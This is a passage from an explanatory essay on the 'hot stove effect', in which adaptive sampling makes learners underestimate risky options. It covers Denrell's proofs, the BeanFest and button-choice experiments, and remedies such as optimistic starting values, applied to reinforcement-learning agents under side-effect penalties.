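Suppose a learner can choose between two options. The sure option always pays 0. The risky option pays +1.2 or −1 with equal chance, so it pays 0.1 on average and is the better choice in the long run. The learner starts with the risky option and keeps a running average of what it has received. If the average falls below 0, it switches to the sure option for good. This is what can happen within three draws:

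| Payoffs from the risky option | Probability | Average so far | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | −1 | Sure option |
| +1.2, −1, −1 | 12.5% | −0.27 | Sure option |
| +1.2, then one more +1.2 and one −1 | 25% | 0.47 | Risky option |
| +1.2, +1.2, +1.2 | 12.5% | 1.2 | Risky option |

There is a 62.5% chance that the learner has given up the better option, usually after a single draw. Across all learners, the average estimate is about −0.27, although the true value is 0.1. If every learner took three draws regardless of the results, their estimates would average exactly 0.1.

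Learners that start well can still have a bad run later. About 87% eventually give up the risky option. A learner that took 1,000 draws before deciding would reject it only about 0.2% of the time.

With a stepwise inaction baseline, the no-op closely resembles the sure option. Its penalty is always exactly zero, so if the task gives an idle agent no reward, the agent can learn the value of a step of doing nothing from one try. The results of acting vary, so the agent can easily underestimate the value of acting, and choosing the no-op does nothing to correct that estimate. The resemblance depends on the baseline, though, because on SafeLife levels with spawners, the simple penalty fluctuated even when the agent stood still, so standing still wasn't a sure option there.

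### Sampling less instead of never

Exploration noise usually keeps an agent from abandoning an action completely. But Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if the learner still chooses a disliked option but does so less often.

In his model, a learner takes $k$ independent draws from an option with mean $u$, and their average is $\bar{x}_1$. It then takes $n$ more draws, where $n$ is at least 1 and is larger when $\bar{x}_1$ is higher. The expected average of all the draws is

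$$E[\bar{x}_2] = u + k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar{x}_1,\ \frac{1}{k+n}\right)$$

The covariance is negative because a better start leads to more draws, which make $1/(k+n)$ smaller. The final average is therefore too low in expectation for any distribution of payoffs that vary. A learner that took more draws after a bad start would have the opposite bias.

The bias arises because later draws dilute a good start more than a bad one. In Denrell's example, payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. After a start that averages +1, the expected final average is 1/6. After an equally likely start that averages −1, it is −2/3. Overall, the expected estimate is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative one. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation and shrinks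 as the number of draws increases.

The result also covers learners that give more weight to recent payoffs, updating their estimate $z$ to $(1-b)z + bx$ after a payoff $x$. For a choice with no later steps, this is the Q-learning update with learning rate $b$.

A more careful learner, such as a Bayesian one, allows for having seen only a few draws. It starts with a prior, a description of how good such options tend to be, and revises it using the rules of probability. Denrell proves that these learners' beliefs are correct on average if the prior is correct. But if payoffs and the prior follow normal distributions, most of the learners still end up believing that their option is worse than the prior mean.

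He simulated this with the same sampling rule and a prior mean of 0, so half of all options were truly worse than 0. When payoffs varied as much as the options' true values, 53.4% of learners ended up with a negative belief. With five times the payoff variance, 57.7% did. The beliefs still average 0 because the pessimists outnumber the optimists but hold milder beliefs, having seen few draws. Using the data better therefore doesn't stop most learners from being too pessimistic, because the bias comes from how they collect it.

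### People learning which beans to eat

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) had people play a computer game called BeanFest. Players started with 100 units of energy and lost one unit per turn. On each turn they saw a bean and decided whether to eat it. Good beans gave 10 units and bad ones took away 10. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, and players learned a bean's effect only if they ate it.

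In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and then classified them as good or bad. They correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. They had judged some good beans to be bad and then avoided them.

A second experiment, with 208 students, tested whether players learned the bad beans better because they paid more attention to losses. Half of the students also found out what each bean they rejected would have done. If attention to losses were the cause, these players should still have learned the bad beans better, but they learned both kinds equally well. A neural network showed the same pattern in a related simulation. It made no errors when it learned from every bean, but it recognised only about 70% of the good beans when it learned only from those it "ate".

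Evidence from choices between sure and risky payoffs is more mixed. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. The students chose the better button 48% of the time. Three pressed it only once, and two never tried it.

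An earlier experiment with the same payoffs had found 63%, which suggests a weaker effect. Fujikawa thinks that a payoff of zero drives people away from the better button, but that their tendency to rely on small samples works against this, because this fairly rare outcome may not appear in them. Teodorescu and Erev write in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives* that people's exploration is especially sensitive to the most frequent outcome of trying something new. For an unskilled agent with a sparse reward, that outcome is often a penalty.

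### Ways to weaken the effect, and what they cost

Denrell and March find that slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias, because the learner reacts less to a few bad results. But the learner also persists longer with options that really are bad.

Some algorithms leave early bad estimates uncorrected by design. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes an algorithm that permanently drops an action the first time it leads to a warning signal. Ameloot proves that if some way of behaving never triggers a signal, the algorithm won't discard it. This suits tasks where the only aim is to avoid trouble. But if a payoff of −1 counted as a warning, every learner in the two-option example would eventually give up the better option. Standing still would also be a perfect solution unless it triggered a signal, and Ameloot suggests adding a signal when a warehouse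 robot exceeds a time limit.

Showing the learner the reward the rejected option would have given removes the bias entirely in the two-option example, as it did in BeanFest. An agent could get this information from a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try another action. In a real room, someone has to take the action, which may break the vase. People often get such information through others. *Hot Stove Effect*, a web page about this research, notes that friends and bosses expose people to activities they would otherwise have avoided. Experience from another controller, such as the walking data that Xing and colleagues put in their robots' replay buffer, can similarly give an off-policy agent information about actions it would have avoided.

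Continued exploration also corrects the estimate, but slowly. After a first payoff of −1, a learner needs between 10 and 20 further draws on average before its estimate is no longer negative. If it chooses the risky option in only 5% of rounds, this takes 200 to 400 rounds. The extra draws don't lower the average payoff here, because the risky option is the better one. Exploring loses far more reward when beginners incur penalties. In the five rooms, an agent that keeps moving at random breaks about 1,000 vases before it completes the route once, for a total of roughly 100 points in penalties against a reward of 1.

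A lighter penalty encourages exploration. In another BeanFest experiment, players accepted 73% of the beans when good ones gave 10 points and bad ones took away 2, but only 63% when good ones gave 2 and bad ones took away 10. The lighter penalty also closed much of the gap in learning between good and bad beans. Advice can help too. In *Attitude learning through exploration*, Eiser, Shook and Fazio (2007) told some of their 90 players that most beans were good and that they should eat when in doubt. The gap disappeared among players who followed this advice closely, though they may have been bolder to begin with. The experimenters advised other players to avoid beans when in doubt, and those who followed that advice most closely rated their strategy more highly. They had seen less evidence against it, much like the MysteryPath agents whose critics made almost no errors.

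Optimistic starting values make a learner explore without the need for random actions. The designer sets the initial estimate for each untried option higher than its likely value, so the learner tries the option until experience lowers the estimate. If the learner in the two-option example begins as if it had already drawn +1.2 ten times, its chance of ever giving up the risky option falls from 87% to about 12%.

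The same head start increases losses if the option is bad. If the risky option gave a reward of +1 or −1.2, it would lose 0.1 per draw on average. The optimistic learner would take 120 to 132 draws on average to abandon it, compared with at most 12 without the head start.

In another BeanFest test, 75 students began by reading notes, supposedly from earlier players, that described a particular kind of bean as good or bad. By their fourth encounter with the beans, players wrongly told that they were good avoided them as often as players who had been correctly warned. Most players wrongly told that the beans were bad kept avoiding them through all 15 encounters.

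Whether a starting value is optimistic depends on the penalties. In the five rooms, a starting value of zero was high enough for Q-learning at first, but too low once the safe moves carried a small penalty. Starting every estimate at 1, the most any route could earn, would fix this, but the agent would try every wrong move once before settling on the safe route, breaking 15 vases. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not where the damage is permanent. Optimism is also harder to maintain in a neural network, because its estimates share parameters.

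### Bad luck and lack of skill

The hot stove effect starts with an estimate that is wrong by chance. The risky option is worth 0.1 whether or not the learner has tried it before, so enough draws would correct the estimate. But an unskilled agent's low estimate for entering the five rooms is correct for its present behaviour, so more entries at the same level of skill would only confirm it, even though the agent could learn to do better.

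This difference affects which remedies work. Slower adaptation protects a learner from overreacting to bad luck, but it didn't help the policy-gradient agent at the door, because its gradients were exact and involved no luck. Seeing the results of options it didn't choose may not help the agent either. A bean has the same effect whoever eats it, but the result of entering a room depends on skill. An unskilled agent shown what would have happened inside would nearly always see itself break a vase. It would benefit only if it also learned from those imagined entries how to move inside the rooms.

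Both problems can occur in the same training run, since an unskilled agent may have a few unusually bad episodes. To tell them apart, a designer could freeze the agent's policy, force it to act rather than choose the no-op at the start of many test episodes, and compare the average return with the agent's estimate for acting. If the measured return is clearly higher, the estimate is wrong and more samples should correct it. If the two agree and both are negative, the agent needs practice that doesn't teach it to stop acting, for example under a penalty that starts near zero.
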